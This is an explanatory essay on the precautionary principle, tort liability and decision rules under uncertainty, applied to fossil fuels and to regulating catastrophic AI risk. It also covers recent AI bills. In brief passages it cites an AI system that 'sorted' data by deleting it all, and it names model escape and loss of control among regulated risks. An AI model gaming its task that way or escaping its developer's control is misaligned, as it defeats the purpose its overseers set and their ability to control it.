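# The precautionary principle, fossil-fuel liability and responsibility for catastrophic harm from AI

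## Basic ideas of precaution and liability

The precautionary principle is the view that lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to put off protective measures. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which courts enforce after the harm has happened. Both bear on who should act, and when, if a product such as a drug, oil or an AI model may do great harm but there is no proof.

In the United States, a drug company must submit clinical trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews them before the drug goes on sale. But the law professor Sharkey (2024) points out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that new evidence of danger is almost sure to appear once a much larger and more varied population takes the drug than took part in the trials.

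Nobody considered the climate when approving the use of oil. The warming comes from burning billions of barrels, each of which does no measurable harm by itself. In *The PP and innovation* (PP stands for precautionary principle), the OECD imagines a modern regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. Knowing today's science, that regulator might well refuse because of global warming, which would also mean refusing industrialisation and the enormous rise in living standards that came with it. Someone deciding in the early 1800s could not have predicted either the warming or these benefits.

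The catastrophe people fear from AI models has not happened. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, describes scientists at a government agency who report that a new technology could do enormous harm to the public, that most researchers in the field think it is dangerous, and that they cannot quantify the danger with any precision. The agency has to decide whether to regulate now or wait for better numbers. The technology in this example is AI, but a drug regulator or an energy ministry could receive a similar report.

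### Risk and uncertainty

In ordinary speech, "risk" means any chance of something bad. Decision theorists use it only for situations in which we know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. A regulator can then multiply the probability of a harm by its size to get an expected loss, and compare that with the cost of preventing the harm. For example, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) considers a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which gives an expected loss of one death.

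Calculating the expected loss does not settle what to do. Sunstein also compares a sure loss of $20 with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses $19.80 on average, slightly less than the sure loss, yet most people would rather pay the $20, which is roughly why they buy insurance. But under risk, people can at least calculate the expected losses and argue about them.

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, used "uncertainty" for alternative outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Precautionary Principles* also includes cases in which people have only partial or imprecise information about the probabilities. Arsenic in American drinking water was such a case. Sunstein reports that a stricter limit might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred, depending on how dangerous low doses are,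 which scientists disagreed about. Many AI experts have put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10% or more. Tokson thinks policymakers should take such figures seriously, but still calls them best guesses.

The encyclopedia uses a separate term, "ignorance", for situations in which we do not know all the possible outcomes. Someone regulating steam engines in 1800 was in that position.

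Calculating expected loss means multiplying harms by their probabilities, so it can't guide decisions when there are no probabilities. Philosophers and economists have proposed other rules for these cases, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### The two errors

A regulator who decides without proof can stop a safe product (a false positive) or allow a dangerous one (a false negative). Asbestos is a standard example of a false negative. By the time researchers had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Sunstein points to the "drug lag" as an example of a false positive, in which demanding tests protect patients from bad medicines but also keep good ones from them.

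Changing how much evidence a regulator needs before banning a product generally trades one error for the other: banning harmless products or allowing dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose an agency screens 1,000 chemicals, of which 50 are dangerous. If it bans on weak evidence, it might miss 5 dangerous chemicals and ban 190 harmless ones. If it waits for strong evidence, it might miss 25 dangerous chemicals but ban only 10 harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather, and in the meantime the product is either on the market or off it. Peterson (2006) wrote that "doing nothing is a decision in itself" in a discussion of environmental threats.

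By convention, scientists guard mainly against false positives, because a false claim, once accepted, distorts later work, whereas future studies may still find a real effect that they miss. A regulator who did the same would leave a suspect product on sale until the evidence of harm was strong. This would do little harm if the product were safe, but could do a great deal if it weren't.

### Acting before harm and acting after it

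Lawyers call action before harm *ex ante* and action after it *ex post*. Before harm, a government can require a licence, as the FDA does for drugs. It can also ban a product, or allow it on the market but impose safety duties such as testing, monitoring or reporting accidents. There are many options between a ban and unconditional approval. For example, the OECD's imaginary regulator could have authorised the steam engine subject to periodic reviews of its effects on health and the environment, or begun with small trials.

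After harm has occurred, the main legal tool is damages, the money a court orders the defendant to pay to the person it injured. Sharkey contrasts safety standards, which a central public authority sets and enforces, with lawsuits, which scattered private individuals bring after they have been harmed.

Companies pay damages after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying them can change what a company does beforehand. If a $1 million safety test would reduce a company's expected damages by $3 million, the company saves money by running the test. If the test would reduce them by only $500,000, the threat of damages gives the company no reason to run it. In theory, then, a producer takes the precautions that cost less than the harm they avert, without any official having to identify them.

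American drug law uses both methods, and Sharkey describes how each informs the other. Lawsuits reveal information about a drug's dangers, manufacturers take it to the FDA, and the FDA can add requirements based on it.

### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed in June 1992. Principle 15 commits states to protect the environment with a "precautionary approach", applied "according to their capabilities". It also provides that, where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

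This wording stops governments from using scientific uncertainty alone as an excuse for delay, but it leaves them other reasons not to act. For example, a ministry that suspects a pesticide of wiping out fish cannot postpone a cost-effective measure merely because the science is unfinished. It can still decline to act because the damage would be minor and reversible, or because the measure costs too much for what it achieves.

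The second text came out of a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others from the United States, Canada and Europe took part. They could not bind anyone, and their principle was bolder than the first text's. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", they declared, "precautionary measures should be taken even if some cause and effect relationships" lack full scientific proof. They added that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public," should carry the burden of proof.

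Wingspread therefore calls for measures, whereas Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delaying them. Wingspread also drops the requirements that the harm be serious or irreversible and that measures be cost-effective. It covers human health as well as the environment, and extends the duty to corporations, communities and individuals as well as states. The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that involves the people who may be affected and examines every alternative, including not going ahead.

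The largest change is in who bears the burden of proof. The pesticide would normally stay on sale until somebody showed that it was harmful, but under Wingspread the maker has to show that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the maker has to prove safety to some threshold. Opponents often take the requirement to be proof of absolute safety, which no product could meet, and the encyclopedia calls that a misconception. The Wingspread text doesn't give a threshold, though, and as Sunstein remarks, everything then depends on what the party with the burden must show.

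Between and beyond these two texts there are many other versions. The legal scholar Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, distinguished four, which in Sunstein's paraphrase come to this:

1. Non-preclusion: scientific uncertainty does not by itself rule out regulating an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
2. Margin of safety: regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
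3. Best available technology: an activity that might do substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless its backers show that it presents no appreciable risk.
4. Prohibitory: regulators ban an activity that might do substantial harm, unless its backers show that it presents no appreciable risk.

The Rio Declaration fits the first version. Toxicologists apply something like the second when they set an acceptable dose for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. Stewart opposed the last two versions, calling such rules "conceptually unsound".

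Precaution and liability are compatible in these documents. Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration requires states to develop law on liability and compensation for victims of pollution. In SEHN's account of Wingspread, those responsible for an activity should both vouch that it is harmless and answer for any damage it causes.

### What an injured person must prove

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, determines when an injured person can recover damages. In an ordinary American injury case, the claimant must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. For example, a customer who falls ill after a pharmacist hands over the wrong tablets must show that the pharmacist owed customers care, that a careful pharmacist would have checked the label, that the tablets caused the illness,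 and that the illness did real damage. The claimant must usually show that each point is more likely true than not.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who runs down a pedestrian while reading a text message is negligent. The duty to take care does not depend on a contract. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Developers of the most capable AI models may therefore already be liable if they carelessly develop, store or release a system that causes physical harm or property damage.

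Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays for the damage however well he built the fence. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the neighbour was careless, but still has to prove that the dog caused the damage.

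Product liability is partly strict and partly based on negligence. In the middle of the twentieth century, American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods. The typical case, in Sharkey's account, was a bottle of Coca-Cola that exploded because of a hairline crack, a flaw that was not part of its design. Later claimants argued that the design itself was defective, or that the manufacturer had not warned them of a danger. For those claims, most courts went back to something closer to negligence, asking whether the benefits of a design outweigh its risks and whether the warning was reasonable. So a patient who sues over a badly made pill may face quite a different test from one who sues over a missing warning.

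### Causation, statistics and costs that fall on others

When an exploding bottle cuts someone, the cause is obvious, but a claimant whose disease has many possible causes has to prove both general and specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) defines general causation as whether a product can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation as whether it caused this claimant's injury. For example, smoking can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour might have grown anyway.

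Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, mostly answers the general question, and seldom through experiments. The National Academies explain in *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) that researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison. Outside drug trials, they have to observe people who were exposed in the course of their lives, and they cannot control the dose.

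Even a flawless study can leave open whether a product caused a particular person's illness. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people develop an illness, but 15 in every 10,000 users of a product do. The product accounts for five extra cases per 10,000 users, but if doctors cannot distinguish those cases from the other ten, nobody can say which five it caused. This is statistical harm, which can be detected as a higher rate of injury in a population but not traced to particular injuries. A separate problem arises when several companies sold the same product and a patient cannot tell whose she took. Some courts have then divided the damages among the companies by share of sales, an approach known as market-share liability.

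Economists analyse the same losses by looking at the person who causes them. A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. For example, a motorist who buys petrol pays nothing towards the flood damage to which the exhaust contributes. Under Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, national authorities should promote the "internalization" of environmental costs, following the approach that the polluter should in principle bear them. A petrol tax can do that without anyone having to identify a victim. An ordinary damages claim, however, has to connect a particular victim with a particular defendant, so the owner of a flooded house who sues an oil company must show how that company's oil, out of all the oil the world has burned, contributed to the flood.

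## The case for regulating before harm is proved

The Rio and Wingspread texts state the precautionary principle without arguing for it. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have since argued for it from different assumptions. Some of their arguments support a permanent ban on a dangerous product, while others support only a pause for testing.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Many defenders of precaution start from maximin, because a regulator who follows it needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

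Maximin gives absurd results as a rule for every decision. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however safe flying is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example: if one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, someone following maximin gives up the chance of 15 because 5 is slightly worse than 6.

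The philosopher Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, therefore defended maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could end in outcomes that nobody could accept.
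4. The threats under discussion are realistic.

Harsanyi's New Yorker example doesn't meet these conditions, because airlines' safety records are public and the Chicago job is much better than the dull one. Gardiner's everyday example of a choice that meets them is insurance. A householder gives up a small premium, which she will hardly miss, to rule out losing everything in a fire. The fit isn't perfect, because insurers know the odds of a house fire fairly well. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions too. He thought disagreements about climate policy were mostly about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

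*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, disputes that his principle matches our intuitions about standard cases of precaution. Its counterexample is navigation, which has many precautionary practices that nobody can rank by strength. This is a good reason to doubt that Gardiner found the core of all precaution, but maximin could still be the right rule wherever his conditions hold.

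The requirement that threats be realistic prevents people from blocking any product just by imagining a horror it might cause. It is harder to apply than it looks, because somebody has to decide which threats are credible, and that is uncomfortably close to estimating a probability. The philosopher Resnik, whose version of the principle the encyclopedia describes, would have regulators look for scientific arguments instead, such as a close precedent or a mechanism by which the harm would occur.

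*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that we lack precise probabilities and should decide as if the unfavourable ones were true. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight in themselves. Better data would remove the first reason for precaution but not the second.

Maximin also ignores missed benefits, so some economists prefer minimax regret, a rule that chooses the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case, where regret is how much worse the result is than the best alternative would have been. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake or make no difference, and would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. If officials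 add the iron and the lake dies anyway, the result is −17, whereas leaving the lake alone can be no worse than −12, so maximin favors leaving it alone. But if the iron would have saved the lake, leaving it alone is 7 points worse than treating it, while treating it is at most 5 points worse than leaving it alone. Minimax regret therefore favors adding the iron. When a possible catastrophe is far larger than the benefit of a product, though, both rules count against releasing it.

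### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take special measures against risks with catastrophic worst cases, even if they can't reliably judge how probable those cases are. This rule is narrower than the strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he is best known in this debate for criticizing. He argues that the strong versions forbid every option, including doing nothing.

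Part of his argument is that people often fail to appreciate the expected value of a very large loss. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of 200 million deaths has an expected loss of 2,000 deaths, but many people would dismiss it as too unlikely to bother with. A regulator who took it as seriously as a certain loss of 2,000 lives would look unusually cautious, even though her arithmetic would be correct.

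Sunstein also argues that politicians have a reason to put off even worthwhile precautions, because the costs usually fall on today's voters and companies while the benefits may arrive decades later. He adds that under uncertainty it can make sense to guard against the worst case.

Sunstein's principle, unlike Gardiner's, can apply even when the possible gains are important. It requires regulators to consider what a precaution costs and whether it creates serious dangers of its own. This makes the principle easier to apply to a useful technology but less decisive, because two officials who accept it can still disagree about how much precaution to take.

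### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, for example by damming a valley. Officials who leave the valley alone this year can still build the dam next year, but if they build it now and then learn that the valley was more valuable than they thought, they can't get it back. Building now therefore means losing the chance to use what they would have learned. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance quasi-option value, and showed that it counts against irreversible development even for a decision-maker who is neither pessimistic nor averse to risk.

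An invented example shows how large this value can be. Suppose releasing a product brings a benefit of 100 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000. The probability of catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1%, and the two are equally likely. Waiting causes a loss of 5 and reveals which probability is right.

| Option | Value if the probability is 0.01% | Value if it is 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
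| Release now | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | −405 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 90 − 5 = 85 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 40 |

Waiting is the best option because the regulator can release the product if new evidence is favorable and refuse if the evidence is unfavorable. The calculation uses ordinary expected value, without maximin or extra weight on bad outcomes.

Waiting can be the better choice even when releasing a product now would do more good than harm on average. If the benefit were 600 instead of 100, immediate release would be worth 95 on average, and an official who considered only approval or rejection would approve it. But waiting would be worth 290, because the official could still block the product if it turned out to do more harm than good.

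The case for waiting depends on learning something. If the regulator in the original example learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same choice afterwards, still refuses, and has lost 5. Learning a little may not help either. Suppose that waiting only allows a test that correctly identifies the probability 90% of the time. A reassuring result would still leave a 10% chance that the product is the dangerous kind, and releasing it would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 900, or −9. The regulator would refuse whatever the result, so the test would be useless. The test has to be right about 92% of the time to make up for the 5 lost by waiting.

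Keeping a product off the market can prevent people from discovering its dangers. This is a serious difficulty when the dangers, like those of some drugs, show up only in wide use. Regulators might learn more from a small, monitored release than from a delay, provided that the release can't cause a catastrophe.

Someone using maximin, by contrast, would consider only the worst outcome and never release the product, because a 0.01% chance of catastrophe remains even after good news. They would give up the 40 that waiting is worth. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports a pause only while there is more to learn.

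### Extreme tails

The example assumed that the catastrophe would cost exactly 100,000. In practice nobody knows how bad the worst case could be, and Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this uncertainty can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. Suppose each step up a scale of disasters multiplies the loss by ten. If the distribution has a thin tail, each step might also be a hundred times less likely than the one before, so it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total soon levels off. If the tail is fat, each step might be only half as likely as the one before, so it adds five times as much, and the expected loss grows without limit.

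Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally from ignorance. Scientists have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and extreme events are rare, so they can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more probable than the best single estimate of the spread would suggest. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C.

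Weitzman combined such a fat tail with the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In the usual formula, the value of an extra dollar to someone with consumption C is C to the power −η, where η measures how quickly that value rises as people get poorer. If η is 2, a person whose consumption falls to a hundredth values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a fat enough tail, the average of C to the power −η is infinite, which implies that society should give up almost anything today to protect consumption in the worst cases. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

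Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. One can cap the loss, for example by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. He argued that the precise-looking results of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change hide this problem.

The economist Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs very particular assumptions about both the tail and human preferences. It implies that people would pay unlimited amounts to remove even the tiniest chance of zero consumption. They would spend trillions of dollars to deflect a killer asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth, but nobody behaves like this. Nordhaus also ran his own model of the climate and the economy with extreme settings, and got a catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive,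 the damage rose very steeply and governments failed to respond. The government response matters because people can change course as evidence comes in, unless the harm arrives too quickly.

Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that the expected loss must be infinite. But he accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. An analyst who leaves out unlikely extremes can still badly underestimate a danger. Weitzman listed runaway computer systems, pandemics and asteroids among the possible catastrophes that might compare with climate change. There are no past catastrophes from advanced AI that analysts could use to estimate the probability of extreme harm, so they have even less evidence than they do for the climate.

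### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) took a stricter position in *The Precautionary Principle*. They were concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses half her money can keep playing, but one who loses all of it can't, however often she won before.

The danger of ruin builds up with repetition. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p) to the power n. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per exposure, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is under 1%. A society that judged each risk separately and found each one acceptable could therefore still face near-certain ruin.

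Taleb and his co-authors limited the principle to irreversible harms that can spread through a whole system. They wanted anyone proposing an activity that risks such harm to carry the burden of proof. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed across the world, but not to small-scale nuclear power, since an accident at one plant does mostly local damage. Many biologists rejected its application to modified crops because they saw no plausible way for the crops to cause global ruin. That dispute is about whether the threat is realistic, a requirement that also caused difficulty in Gardiner's version.

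The arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with each exposure as people learn from experience, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 1,000. Developers release AI in a long series of models, so the total risk depends a good deal on whether later models are safer or more dangerous than earlier ones.

### Applying the arguments to AI

Tokson applies maximin to AI. He thinks precaution is justified when a new technology creates a nontrivial but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, and that AI is a prime example. He was responding to an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting anyone's freedom.

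He answers in part that the estimates have some basis, because an extinction scenario has several steps and each has precedents. Forecasters can look at chess and Go to judge whether AI will surpass people, and at cases such as a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it all to judge whether AI will pursue the wrong goals. They can look at the extinctions humans have caused to judge what a more capable species does to others. They can then multiply the probabilities of the steps.

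This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't produce a precise figure. Suppose a forecaster gives the three steps probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. If each guess could be twice too high or twice too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. That range can show that the danger is worth investigating, but it leaves a regulator in much the same position as the one in the waiting example.

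Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers think AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms. Someone following maximin would never make that comparison, so in practice his view is closer to Sunstein's than to Gardiner's.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They say that most experts who give such warnings claim only that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, not that one is likely. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that states must protect the right to life against threats of this kind even without scientific certainty.

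This argument is weakest on the principle's legal status. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was a general principle of international law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours are still disputed. Even if they are right about the obligation, it would leave open how strict the regulation should be. They also rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero, but almost any powerful technology carries some risk.

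AI fits some of Gardiner's conditions well. Experts disagree widely about the probabilities, and human extinction is clearly unacceptable. It is harder to show that there is little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, which is another of his conditions. Druzin and his co-authors themselves describe AI's promise as enormous. A patient with an incurable disease, who might live if AI speeds up medical research, has a great deal to gain. The guaranteed minimum is also hard to identify, because a world without more advanced AI would still face pandemics and wars, some of which AI might help to prevent.

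Aldred's interpretation, as reported in the encyclopedia, offers one way to defend the condition. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain, however large, can outweigh them. This is plausible for extinction. But if no gain could justify even a tiny chance of extinction, the condition would rule out a great many technologies, and the requirement that threats be realistic would be nearly the only limit on what the principle prohibits.

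A better answer is to look at what people would give up. A permanent ban on advanced AI would deprive them of all its benefits, so the condition clearly fails. If safety tests delayed the technology by six months, they would lose only the benefits from those months, which is a much smaller loss but still a real one, above all for anyone who dies in that time. Gardiner's argument is therefore much stronger as a case for testing than for a ban, provided the tests can show whether the threat is realistic.

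### How much evidence governments need

Laws and bills on AI differ in how much evidence of danger officials need before they can act. Officials generally need little or none to require tests and reports, but more to stop a model.

| Rule | Harm in question | What officials need in order to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | A court order against a developer that breached its duties, for example by releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of such harm |
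| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The law gives them no such power |
| European Union's AI Act | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale | A judgement that restriction or withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Anthropic's draft bill (published in October 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A court order, after showing a foreseeable and imminent risk |

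SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The developer of such a model had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Druzin and his co-authors quote a legislative analysis that describes the bill's target as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The heaviest penalties, however, required evidence that a violation had caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

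Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He accepted that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He also thought the bill was wrong to single out the largest models, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure instead of restricting releases. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. In the waiting example, SB 53 would help officials learn which probability is right but would not let them hold back the product in the meantime.

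The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer can try to rebut this presumption but bears the burden of proof, as the Wingspread participants wanted. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. If the European Commission's evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that don't comply can be fined. The Act's main text doesn't directly confront human extinction, as Druzin and his co-authors complain, but the code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply lists loss of control over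 AI among the risks they should assess.

Anthropic's draft sets the highest standard of evidence of the four. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published the company's confidential draft of a federal bill. Under the draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its case to a federal court in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if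 they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft directs the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm the public might suffer if the model stays available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53.

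Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics that the draft's damage thresholds came directly from California law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The numbers do match those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on, and those risks need only be foreseeable and material. The draft uses them to define what officials must prove before they can stop a model, and the risk must also be imminent.

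The meaning of "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. In the waiting example, the more dangerous product has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and releasing it is worth −900, so stopping it is clearly right. But an official would have to tell the judge that there is a 99% chance of no catastrophe. The judge might accept a 1% chance as an imminent risk, or might think that "imminent" means close and likely. If judges took the second view, the government could rarely use the power against the uncertain dangers that the arguments for precaution are about.

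Cimino responded that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The company had recent reason to worry, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law. A commentary in Just Security urged the department to explain publicly what threat it was addressing and what would resolve it. So even if the legal power to block models is weak, officials may block them under other laws that don't require them to explain their evidence.

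Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. American workplace law already allows something like this. An inspector needs to show only a danger of death or serious physical harm, not a threat to more than 50 people, and a judge can halt the work for up to five days before the employer has a chance to respond.

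## The case against precautionary regulation

Much of the case against precaution is that stopping something can itself endanger people. They may depend on a medicine, a power station or an AI model, or may replace it with something worse. Halting work on an unsafe building site, by contrast, rarely endangers anyone else. Economists have tried to measure the harm from closing power stations in Japan and Germany.

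### Risks on every side

Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. He takes a strong version to require regulation whenever a product might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation might also do harm, so the rule that requires it also forbids it, along with leaving the product alone and every measure in between.

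He gives many examples. A ban on asbestos protects workers, but some of the substitutes also cause cancer. A ban on genetically modified crops avoids an unknown ecological danger but may keep cheaper, more nutritious rice from poor countries. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water can bankrupt small water companies, whose customers then dig wells. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said this had happened in parts of the American West and Midwest where natural arsenic reached 700 parts per billion, compared with the limit of 10 under discussion.

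Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about disasters that come easily to mind. The risks they notice vary from place to place. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

These objections do not apply to the weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio text, which Sunstein defends. He calls them truisms but thinks they are worth stating, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence: weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls on the product. He also largely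 approves of the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which call for precautions that are proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

Defenders who want the precautionary principle to be more than a truism still have to answer the charge that it leads to paralysis. The philosopher Daniel Steel does so in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He treats the principle as a template that is completed by specifying how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. Proportionality means that the precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. It includes consistency, which means that the completed version must not also rule out the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that meet these requirements, regulators should prefer the cheaper ones.

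For example, if any possible harm is enough to trigger the precautionary principle, the principle requires a carbon tax, because warming may hurt people, and also forbids it, because expensive energy may hurt people. If the harm must be catastrophic and scientists must find its mechanism credible, the principle still requires the tax but no longer forbids it, because nobody has described a credible way for a moderate carbon tax to cause a catastrophe.

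Steel's answer works when the dangers on one side are much worse or much better supported than those on the other. It is less helpful to a country choosing between reactors, which might melt down, and coal, which adds to global warming. A version of the precautionary principle that counts both dangers as credible catastrophes forbids both options. The regulator then has to compare the two dangers, much as a cost-benefit analyst would.

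### Imagined catastrophes and a proof of inconsistency

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version of the principle that applies to any possible catastrophe but not to lesser harms. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs whatever they give up by believing. The usual reply to Pascal is that some other possible god might punish that belief. This version of the principle has the same problem. Cutting fossil fuel use might prevent a climate disaster, but it might also lead to a depression, political turmoil and finally a nuclear war. If possibility is enough, the nuclear war counts as much as the climate disaster, and anyone can justify or block any measure by imagining a catastrophe it might prevent or cause.

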